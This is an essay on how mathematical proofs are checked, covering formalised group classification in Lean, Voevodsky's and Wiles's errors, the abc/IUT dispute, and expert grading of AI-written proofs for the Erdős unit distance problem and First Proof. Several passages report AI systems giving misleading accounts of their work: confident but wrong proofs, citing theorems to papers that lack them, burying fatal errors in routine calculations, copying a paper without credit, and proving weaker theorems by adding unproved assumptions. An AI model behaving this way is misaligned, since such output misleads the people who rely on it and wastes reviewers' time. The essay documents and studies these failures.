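So the specialists' list was right even though some of their arguments for it were wrong. Buzzard (2022) writes in *What is the point of computers?* that small errors are common in human proofs and that mathematicians are good at fixing them. Walter's error only partly fits this description, because it went uncorrected for 40 years. Axiom was also able to ask two people who had helped build the classification, whereas a team that found the same error in 2050 would have to work without them.

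### Who has checked the definitions?

Lean's kernel has checked every step of Axiom's proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement correctly expresses the classification theorem. Early in the project, agents often proved a theorem only after adding an assumption that nobody had proved. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid proofs of the weaker theorems. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on them.

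The final statement is short, but it uses definitions of all 26 sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard counts around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. He had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

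This is better evidence than it may seem, because the formal theorem states that every finite simple group matches one on the list. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But a definition could also be too broad. If one of the infinite families accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be trivially true, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

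Other theorems can test these definitions too. Richard Borcherds proved monstrous moonshine, a connection between the Monster and certain functions in number theory. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) contains a formal proof of moonshine that uses Axiom's definition of the Monster unchanged. It shows that Axiom's group is the full symmetry group of an algebraic structure that mathematicians had built separately. A faulty definition would be very unlikely to pass this test, although the test covers only one of the 26 sporadic groups.

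Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, draws a less optimistic lesson from connecting the moonshine and classification code. Expert review of definitions takes a lot of work, so people are tempted to skip it and build on any code that compiles. Guu calls the result "semantic debt" and argues that users end up trusting the judgment of maintainers and expert communities, as mathematicians always have. Both views of reuse can be right. Building on a definition tests it if a wrong definition would make the new theorem false. Otherwise, reuse only gives more people a reason to assume that someone else has read the definition.

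Smaller results are easier to vet. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a separate attempt to formalise parts of the classification, includes the Feit–Thompson theorem, that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable. Mathlib defines all the terms in the formal statement, so a reader doesn't have to trust any new definitions.

### Voevodsky's two mistakes

Vladimir Voevodsky won the Fields Medal in 2002 for work on motivic cohomology, which adapts tools from the study of shapes to the solutions of polynomial equations. He described two of his mistakes in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

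The proof of the first lemma in Spencer Bloch's groundbreaking 1986 paper on the subject was wrong. The new proof replaced one paragraph with 30 pages. Voevodsky avoided the lemma by relying on a paper he wrote in 1992–93.

From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied Voevodsky's paper in seminars and used it in their work, but none of them noticed a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. Voevodsky discovered it only in 1999–2000, when he was lecturing on the material at the Institute and Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, was taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but Voevodsky found a weaker, more complicated one that was enough for all the applications, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

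Voevodsky thought trust helped explain why readers had missed his error. He wrote that when a trusted author gives a technical argument that resembles correct ones, it is "hardly ever checked in detail". If ten readers check independently and each has a 30% chance of catching a mistake, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7 to the power 10, or about 3%. If all ten skip the lemma because they trust the author, the chance is 100%. A seminar of experts may therefore provide less assurance than one person who checks every line.

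The second mistake was in a paper Voevodsky wrote with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. They claimed that a certain kind of algebraic structure could represent every shape, if shapes count as the same when they differ only by continuous stretching and bending. In 1998 Carlos Simpson released a counterexample showing that these structures could not capture all the relevant information about an ordinary sphere. Kapranov and Voevodsky had already considered a similar objection and persuaded each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until the autumn of 2013.

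Part of the problem was that Simpson had not shown where Voevodsky and Kapranov's proof went wrong, so other mathematicians had two arguments with opposite conclusions and did not know which contained the mistake. Voevodsky also blamed reputation. By 1998 he and Kapranov were both well known, and nobody came forward to challenge them. Other researchers quietly stopped using the result, which protected their own work but gave no warning to a newcomer who read only the original paper.

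These experiences led Voevodsky to start using a proof assistant for his own mathematics, and he spent much of the rest of his career developing new foundations for such systems. The kernel of a proof assistant checks a proof the same way no matter who wrote it, and it would have rejected his lemma in 1993 if anyone had been able to write the paper in a formal language at the time.

### Why the gap in Wiles's proof was found quickly

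Andrew Wiles also had an excellent reputation when he announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in June 1993. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles had worked on it almost entirely alone for seven years. Newspapers around the world reported his success before anyone had refereed the proof, according to Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*.

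Barry Mazur, an editor at *Inventiones Mathematicae*, divided Wiles's manuscript of about 200 pages among six referees. Nick Katz refereed the part where Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of an object called a Selmer group, and Katz's emailed questions exposed the flaw. Wiles had tried to get this limit by extending a recent method of Victor Kolyvagin and Matthias Flach, but the extension did not work in the cases he needed.

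Wiles accepted that the gap was real but did not say so publicly until December. He worked on it with his former student Richard Taylor, and in September 1994 he saw that an approach he had abandoned years earlier could succeed where the newer method had failed. The *Annals of Mathematics* published the repaired proof in 1995 as two papers, one written with Taylor.

Katz's questions worked because he and Wiles agreed on what would count as an answer. Both knew the method of Kolyvagin and Flach, and both could see that a particular construction was missing. By 2001 Taylor and three colleagues had extended the repaired argument to prove in full a conjecture that Wiles had needed only part of. To do this, they had to understand how the original proof worked.

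Even so, Buzzard (2019) said in *The future of mathematics?* that probably no human, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which takes thousands of pages counting all the earlier results it uses. He said mathematicians accept the proof because it is modular, so different people can vouch for different parts. He also described mathematics as having a "system of elders" who decide which proofs are right. This system can miss errors. According to a news report that Wheeler passed on to a mailing list in December 2024, Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error in a 60-year-old proof while helping to translate the Fermat argument for a computer. Mathematicians quickly fixed it.

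When Anthropic asked Buzzard in 2026 to look at Claude's formal proof of the theorem, he told the company he could make no claims about it until he had seen it compile. His machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled. The theorem is only about powers of whole numbers, so a reader can check its formal statement far more easily than Axiom's classification.

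### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. Let d be the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330. One exception is 3 + 125 = 128. Since 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, the only primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is 30.

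The conjecture, as O'Neil (2012) states it in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, is that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy c > d¹⁺ᵋ. The triple 3 + 125 = 128 still satisfies this inequality when ε is 0.4, because d is 30 and 30 to the power 1.4 is about 117.

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected number theorist at Kyoto University, posted four long papers on his website setting out what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. He claimed that they proved the abc conjecture. The papers used so much new terminology that most number theorists could not judge them. Ivan Fesenko, one of the theory's supporters, acknowledged in *Fukugen* (2016) that studying them had been challenging. A small group, including Yuichiro Hoshi and Go Yamashita in Kyoto, say they have understood and confirmed the proof.

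O'Neil argued a few months after the papers appeared that Mochizuki had not proved the conjecture, because an author has to convince other mathematicians that a proof is correct. In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), Mochizuki describes a vicious cycle in which mathematicians will not study the theory without some confidence that it is right, but cannot gain that confidence without studying it. Both points are reasonable. A correct proof may take years of preparation to understand, but few people will put in that time if no one they trust can explain the proof.

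### The dispute over Corollary 3.12

In March 2018 Peter Scholze, a number theorist at Bonn, and Jakob Stix, an expert in the area of geometry from which IUT grew, spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi. They concluded that the proof fails at Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, and explained why in *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018).

In his own simplified account of IUT, Mochizuki links two copies of a number system by a rule that raises each number to its Nth power. The rule preserves multiplication but not addition. It also multiplies an object's "height" h, which is roughly its arithmetical complexity, by N. IUT is supposed to show that the height nevertheless grows by at most a small error C, so Nh ≤ h + C and therefore h ≤ C/(N − 1). If N were 10 and C were 18, for example, h could be at most 2. Such a limit on the height leads to the abc conjecture.

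Scholze and Stix objected that the heights in the two copies can be compared only on a common scale. When they applied one consistently, they found that the factor N did not disappear and the error had to be large enough to absorb it. In the simplified version, C would have to be at least (N − 1)h. Putting that value into the inequality gives h ≤ h, which is true for every h and so puts no limit on it. They thought small changes could not rescue the strategy.

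Mochizuki replied that they had simplified away the theory's essential idea. In his view, the two copies must keep separate labels because they share multiplication but not addition, and Scholze and Stix had treated them as the same. He was still making this case seven years later in *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), which has a section on "issues of identification". If the simplified version leaves out something essential, its failure doesn't refute the original proof. But Scholze and Stix had asked what the labels add to the calculation, and the answers have not satisfied them or most other number theorists.

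Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona holds a third view, that Mochizuki's papers omit a way of producing the many different versions of arithmetic the argument needs. Joshi has proposed a theory that would supply it, but neither Mochizuki nor Scholze has accepted that it settles the matter.

*Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* published Mochizuki's papers in 2021, more than eight years after they first appeared. The journal belongs to his institute, and he was the journal's chief editor, though he took no part in the decision. The referees may have been thorough, but outsiders cannot question them or read their reports. Scholze reviewed the published papers for the database zbMATH and repeated that the argument for Corollary 3.12 is not a proof.

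Reuse has not helped much either. A 2022 paper by Fesenko, Mochizuki and three others works out explicit numerical estimates from IUT, but all five accept the theory, so the paper does not independently check the disputed step. A false consequence is also unlikely to expose an error, because most number theorists expect the abc conjecture to be true, and an invalid proof of a true statement can lead to correct applications.

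Mochizuki has answered questions at length, in person and in writing, so unwillingness to respond cannot explain the stalemate. Wiles and Katz could agree that a step was missing, but Mochizuki and his critics disagree about whether there is a gap. The critics think the proof is missing a step, while he thinks they have misread a simple argument.

### Trying to settle it in Lean

Two groups have turned to formalisation. Mochizuki reported in April 2026 that he and his colleagues had written "skeletal" Lean code for the last part of the argument for Corollary 3.12. He considers the logic simple and values Lean mainly for communicating it precisely. The code was not yet ready for public release, and he placed it early in the first of five stages.

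The other group, Project LANA, belongs to ZEN University in Japan and began preparations in 2023. Its leader, Fumiharu Kato, has written a popular book about IUT, so the team did not start out hostile to the theory. *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (ZEN University, 2026) summarises the interim report the team released in July. Many members could not see how Corollary 3.12 follows from Theorem 3.11, the step Scholze and Stix had questioned. The IUT papers do not make clear, for instance, why two calculations of a certain volume must agree. The team suspended judgment on whether IUT proves the abc conjecture, because the proof could have a real gap or they might not understand the theory deeply enough.

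LANA's report supports the critics' complaint that the papers do not explain this step adequately, since people who wanted to formalise the theory could not follow it either. It does not show that the step is false. Working Lean code would help settle the question, depending on what the code assumes. Mochizuki's skeletal code starts from an intermediate result that he calls "3.11.5", a name that does not appear in the original papers. Lean can confirm that the corollary follows from this result. If the code assumes the disputed comparison of heights, it will compile even if Scholze and Stix are right, and Mochizuki will still have to prove his assumptions. But both sides would then have a precise statement to argue about, which they have lacked since 2012.

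## The unit distance problem and First Proof: experts read AI-written proofs

Number theorists have had 14 years to argue about Mochizuki's papers, but when mathematicians began receiving AI-written proofs in large numbers in 2026, they had days or weeks to judge them. Nine mathematicians checked and rewrote an OpenAI model's disproof of a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős, and about thirty graded AI solutions to ten smaller problems for a project called First Proof. An earlier OpenAI claim, made in October 2025, failed because its results were correct but already known.

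### Ten solutions that were already in print

Erdős left more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website and marks which are still open. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University thought problem 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

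Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on his site means only that he personally does not know of a paper that solves the problem. Weil deleted the post.

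A referee who checked these ten proofs line by line would have found nothing wrong with them. Someone had to search the literature to catch the mistake, and AI models are good at such searches. Howlett reports that Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper solves another Erdős problem without mentioning it.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a later claim that users of Bloom's site checked more carefully. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. Erdős had stated the problem vaguely, and other users decided that the solution covered only part of what he meant. The paper reports that Barreto went back to the model on 5 January 2026 and got a solution to the full version. Another user then looked for an earlier solution and found none. An AI system called Aristotle had proved the result in Lean, but Lean's kernel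 doesn't check whether a statement is the one Erdős meant or whether somebody proved it decades ago.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly distance 1 apart if we place n points in the plane. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because each point has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

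We can do better by counting a longer distance. In a grid with whole-number coordinates, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. If we shrink the grid by a factor of √65, those distances become 1 and there are nearly 8n pairs at distance 1. As n grows, we can replace 65 with numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways. Erdős used this to get n to the power 1 + c/log log n pairs, where c is a constant and c/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows.

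He conjectured that nobody could do much better. For any fixed ε > 0, he expected fewer than n¹⁺ᵋ pairs once n is large enough. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a constant times n to the power 4/3.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof shows that, for some fixed ε > 0 and infinitely many n, there are arrangements of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵋ pairs at distance 1. The nine mathematicians published a human-digested proof, a version they had understood, shortened and reorganised.

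Readers have to check this result by following the argument, because the point sets are too large to draw and count. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gets an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That exponent guarantees at least 2n pairs at unit distance among n points only when n has more than 10³⁶ digits. Will Sawin, one of the paper's nine authors, improved the exponent to 1.014, but n still has to be more than 10²¹.

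### How the construction works

The points in Erdős's grid represent Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. We can write 65 as a sum of two squares in two ways because its prime factors, 5 and 13, factor further in this system. For example, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i). Erdős used more and more primes of this kind within the Gaussian integers, while the OpenAI model used a fixed set of primes in larger and larger number systems.

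A number in one of these systems has f coordinates, each of which is a point in a plane. Some numbers are at distance exactly 1 from zero in every coordinate, so adding one of them to any other number moves every coordinate by 1. If we take all the numbers with a given denominator whose coordinates lie inside discs of a fixed size, and keep only the first coordinate of each, we get a set of points in a plane with many pairs at distance 1.

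The number of points and the number of pairs both grow exponentially with f. To see why the method works, suppose there are 100ᶠ points and 110ᶠ pairs (these figures are invented). Since 110 is about 100 to the power 1.02, a set of n points has about n to the power 1.02 pairs. The exponent stays at 1.02 however large f becomes, which contradicts the conjecture.

The digested proof makes the pairs outgrow the points as follows.

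1. Let uᶠ be the number of elements at distance 1 from zero in every coordinate, and let v be a limit on how lopsided the arrangement of numbers is. The pairs outgrow the points if u is greater than 36v/π.
2. Work by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich in the 1960s provides an endless sequence of number systems in which f grows but v stays fixed.
3. In each system, a chosen prime splits into f pairs of factors. For each pair there are k + 1 ways to combine powers of the two factors, which makes (k + 1)ᶠ combinations in total.
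4. These combinations produce at least (k + 1)ᶠ/r²ᶠ elements of the kind we want, where r is a fixed number. So u is at least (k + 1)/r², and we can choose k large enough to satisfy the condition in step 1.

Sawin explains why people had missed this. In any fixed number system, the natural version of the method gives the same result as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a larger system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using systems of growing size, but he found the idea "very scary" to work with.

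### What the nine mathematicians checked

OpenAI had tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, but did not say in its announcement how many there were or how its staff picked out this proof. According to Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), Lijie Chen used the model and Sellke and Sawhney verified the proof. Sawhney had by then joined OpenAI too, so the first two people to vouch for the proof worked there.

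They then asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof, because he knew Golod and Shafarevich's construction. He wrote that he soon convinced himself it was correct. OpenAI also sent the proof to the other eight, who include specialists in number theory and combinatorics.

Most of the people who knew the problem best could not check the solution. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, believes everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem, but the hard part of the proof is algebraic number theory. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, who know that subject, had never heard of the problem before they saw the solution. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had thought about the problem a little, wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail.

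Alon and colleagues' joint version, which they call "human-verified", includes a complete proof that relies on published theorems. In their individual remarks, Litt says he checked the original, Bloom calls it completely valid, and Tsimerman says he would accept it for any journal. Others mostly discuss what the result means, so the nine signatures do not represent nine independent checks.

Their rewriting of the proof is better evidence that it is correct than their signatures are. The model had used many primes, and Sawin saw how to use just one. To make that change, he had to understand what the other primes were for. He then went through every step again to get the exponent of 1.014. An error in the main idea would have had to go unnoticed both times.

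The nine also did the literature search that was missing in October. They found that the central ideas closely resembled earlier work, including a 2021 paper by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna, and Wood complained that the AI-written paper did not give such work proper credit. She also suspected that the same experts could have found the counterexample in about the time they spent reading the solution, but nobody had had a reason to ask them. Bloom asked himself whether the proof had taught mathematicians something about discrete geometry, and answered with a "moderated yes". The proof showed that number theory is more useful to the subject than they had thought, but it gave them no new geometric tools.

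Victor Wang pointed out that checking went smoothly because the whole argument fits into a few pages. He thought people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer proof. Wood warned that it will often be easier for an AI system to convince people that it has a proof than to find one.

### First Proof's first batch

OpenAI had already selected the unit distance proof as a success before readers saw it. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, quotes Terence Tao's general complaint: "Successes are announced and failures are not." First Proof was an attempt to count both successes and failures.

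On 5 February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten questions from their unpublished research, and kept the answers encrypted. Anyone could try the questions with any AI system for about a week. According to Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the organisers had already tested public models and received confident proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct. For one of those two, a nearly identical proof turned out to exist already.

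OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five with a high chance of being correct. The company had first thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Staff had also given the model some help by suggesting promising strategies to retry, asking for clearer explanations after experts commented, and sometimes choosing the best of several attempts.

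Google's system Aletheia appeared to solve six of the First Proof problems, but experts disagreed about one of them, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Aletheia produced two submissions for problem 7. One was valid, and the other contained what *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls a "highly concealed, fatal error".

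Litt said that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". They would overstate a theorem they cited, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, found the mistakes strange: "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers had arranged no formal grading and found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet.

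### Thirty referees for ten problems

For the second batch, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. They chose ten unpublished problems with human proofs of at most eight pages. They accepted only systems built on public models, and gave each one 24 hours without human help. On 4 and 5 June, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the solutions, knowing the systems only by random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors used their reports to give it one of four verdicts.

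- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining complaints are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** there may be a few errors, but they are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** a flaw in carrying out the strategy needs significant work.
- **Reject:** it is not clear that anyone could rescue the strategy.

The first two count as a pass. When a referee was unsure whether a gap was minor or major, the editors asked whether a knowledgeable mathematician could fix it without anyone having to review the correction. A correct and comprehensible solution passed even if it was badly written.

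Three of the systems were harnesses, which are programs that repeatedly call AI models to draft, check and revise an answer. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness mainly used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI also entered without a harness.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
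| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because a technical fault stopped it from answering problem 6, and faults also disrupted Momus's run. In total, 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5 impressed the referees with an approach different from the human one.

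### A wrong citation at the key step

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also presented its answer to problem 5 as a complete proof, but all three referees rejected it. The problem is to determine whether an equation has at most one invariant measure, a statistical pattern that stays the same over time once the system has settled into it. The equation describes a quantity that changes under random noise and gets an extra push whenever it passes through zero.

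The model correctly showed that one such pattern exists. To rule out a second, it needed a property, which it called the "key point", to hold from every starting state, and it cited a published theorem for this. One referee noticed that the theorem guarantees the property only from almost every starting state. Any exceptions have zero probability under the first pattern, but a second pattern could consist entirely of them. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error, because the theorem is real and the reader has to know exactly what it says.

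Other false citations were easier to catch. For problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, and Guth's paper does not contain it. All three referees noticed. For problem 3, the UCLA harness relied on a false lemma, and the referees constructed a counterexample to it. Momus invented a wrong definition for problem 10 and tried to prove the opposite of the right answer for problems 1 and 8.

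Some correct solutions had serious citation problems. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 2 followed a paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places, down to the labels, and never cited it. The referees said a journal would probably have rejected a human author's paper for this. The proof passed because the grades depended mainly on correctness.

Many of the wrong solutions failed at the hardest step. The referees often saw routine material in meticulous detail, followed by a vague appeal to "standard arguments" where the difficulty began. Expert readers already concentrate on the hardest step, which helps them catch these errors. But Litt had seen crucial mistakes hidden in tedious calculations in the first batch, so referees cannot safely skip the routine parts.

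### Where the referees disagreed

The disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe were mostly about how serious a flaw was. One referee thought ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 was essentially flawless, while another wanted minor revisions because some wording was hard to understand.

ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 relied on a "fact" wrongly described as being in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time looking for a proof. They came up with some ideas but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. They debated whether the solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection, and the editors rejected it.

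It was unclear what should count as solving Problem 3, which was to find all probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. Nobody knows the full answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and found counterexamples for others. The referees passed this result because they judged it correct and new, although, like the contributors' result, it was only a partial answer.

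### How much expert time this took

If each of the thirty referees worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours on 39 solutions, or about 12 hours on each, though no solution was longer than 12 pages. On the same estimate, the ten solutions from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took about 120 hours to grade. The model wrote them in under six hours for $117. First Proof paid its referees. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading an AI solution "a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*.

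The 480 hours do not include preparing the test. According to Gilbert in *First Proof, Second Proof*, mathematicians wrote about 20 candidate problems, and a human referee checked the accompanying solutions. The contributors already knew the answers, which gave the graders an advantage that nobody has with an open problem. When Momus tried to prove something false, the referees could reject its solution without finding the faulty step.

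The unit distance proof had no answer key, but it was short and dealt with a famous problem. Nine leading mathematicians were glad to read it, and some spent extra time improving it. Few AI-written theorems will get that much attention. First Proof's method is easier to repeat because organisers can pay referees and give them a deadline, but it still needs two or three competent checkers for every solution, even those that turn out to be worthless.

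### What has changed since June 2026

The best systems have improved. In the third batch, in October 2026, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own, at a total cost of $36, according to First Proof (2026). Of the other three systems, MerLean solved four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which uses a freely downloadable model, none. Between them, the five systems solved all ten. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against combining these results with June's, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

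The new scoring accounts for the referees' time. A wrong solution can now score less than a blank answer, which scores zero. Siege submitted nothing for five problems, so the referees had five fewer doubtful proofs to read. But the organisers still needed thirty experts for two days.

Old open problems are much harder for these systems. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models a budget of $300 each per problem to settle 68 open Erdős problems in Lean, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%. A company can still produce more than specialists can read by making more attempts and choosing from a wider range of problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI released preprints on 372 open problems in one day in October. Refereeing them all would take about 4,500 hours at 12 hours each.

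## OpenAI's 2026 theorems: when the formal proof and the paper differ

From August 2026, OpenAI published its most important theorems with both a paper and a formal proof in Lean. The Lean proof often confirms slightly less than the paper claims, and sometimes it reaches the paper's conclusion by a different argument.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the formal statement, the theorem in the paper and the achievement that the company advertises. For example, the Lean theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even covers only 0, 1, 2 and so on. A paper might claim the same for negative numbers, and a press release might announce a breakthrough in number theory. The formal certificate would guarantee only the Lean theorem. To judge the press release, a reader would need to know what other mathematicians had already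 done.

### The ten results of August 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model found the arguments, people turned them into papers with its help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. OpenAI says finding the ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total, not the $2,000 each that Collas reported.

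The papers fill 249 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a file in the release lists twelve main results with their Lean names, so anyone checking the translation into Lean has only twelve statements to read. In the same file, OpenAI gave the review status as "agent-reviewed".

Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters from a review project they took part in. None of the assessments contains a main-result error that was confirmed by further checking.

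| Chapter | Result | Assessments | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upper limits on how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space | 2 | Nobody derived all the estimates again |
| 2 | Upper limits on the size of error-correcting codes | 2 | Some parts need a further specialist |
| 3 | A non-sofic group | 2 | Conventions in the cited results need careful matching |
| 4 | A counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Only one assessment |
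| 5 | Lower limits on the work needed to compute the permanent of a matrix | 3 | How new the methods are |
| 6 | Quantum games played many times at once | 1 | None, after the assessor withdrew an objection |
| 7 | The difficulty of finding the closest lattice point | 2 | Some calculations are abbreviated |
| 8 | Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Several steps are too compressed to check |
| 9 | Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 1 | Only one assessment |
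| 10 | Two conjectures about networks that avoid given patterns | 2 | One calculation is missing |

Not all 18 assessments are complete checks. For chapter 1, an assessor recalculated the central constant, about 0.604, but did not work through every estimate. The project's records also don't always show how much of an assessment an AI system wrote.

Chapter 6 is about a game in which two players who cannot communicate answer separate questions and win if their answers fit together. OpenAI's theorem is that if they play many rounds at once, their chance of winning all of them falls exponentially with the number of rounds, even if they share quantum entanglement. An assessor thought that winning and losing were swapped in one lemma. In the paper, Wᵢ means that the players win round i, and Wᵢ with a bar over it means that they lose. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped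 the bar, so a condition on the chance of losing became a condition on the chance of winning. The objection made sense for the altered formula, but the project withdrew it after someone looked at the typeset page. An AI reviewer that reads extracted text could easily make the same mistake.

Chapter 8 determines the largest possible volume of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Its two assessors disagreed about whether anyone could check the chapter as written. One asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major revisions because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify, but found no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the verification as incomplete and consider this the most substantial reservation about the release.

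That reservation concerns the written argument. Lean has accepted a proof of chapter 8's main result, as it has for the other nine. If the formal statement matches Ehrhart's conjecture, the conjecture is true even if the written proof has a gap. In that case, the remaining uncertainty is whether the paper correctly explains why it is true.

### What later papers added

Other mathematicians soon built on the August results, and their work most directly supports chapter 7, on the closest vector problem. The problem is to find which point of a lattice, a regular grid in n dimensions, is nearest to a given target. OpenAI showed that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can always find a lattice point within n^(1/400) times the shortest distance. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a later paper by Song raises this factor to almost n^(1/8). For n = 100 million, the first factor is about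 1.05 and the second is almost 10. If the two papers use the same definitions and assumptions, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's weaker one.

The support for chapter 3 comes from mathematicians who reused its ideas. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as we like, and nobody had found a non-sofic group before. Francesco Fournier-Facio used OpenAI's criterion to construct different non-sofic groups. Kun and Andreas Thom studied how the proof worked and derived more examples. In *A conditional construction of a nonhyperlinear group and the centralizer problem*, Thom (2026) then applied the same mechanism to a related open problem. These mathematicians had to understand the central idea, but none of them went through OpenAI's paper line by line.

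For chapter 8, Liu worked out which shapes reach the maximum volume. This result adds to OpenAI's theorem but does not verify the steps that the second assessor could not follow.

Fournier-Facio and some other mathematicians objected to how OpenAI described its achievement. The company first wrote that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step in the non-sofic proof combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere packing proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and he accused OpenAI of misconduct. OpenAI corrected its wording and promised small updates to the paper.

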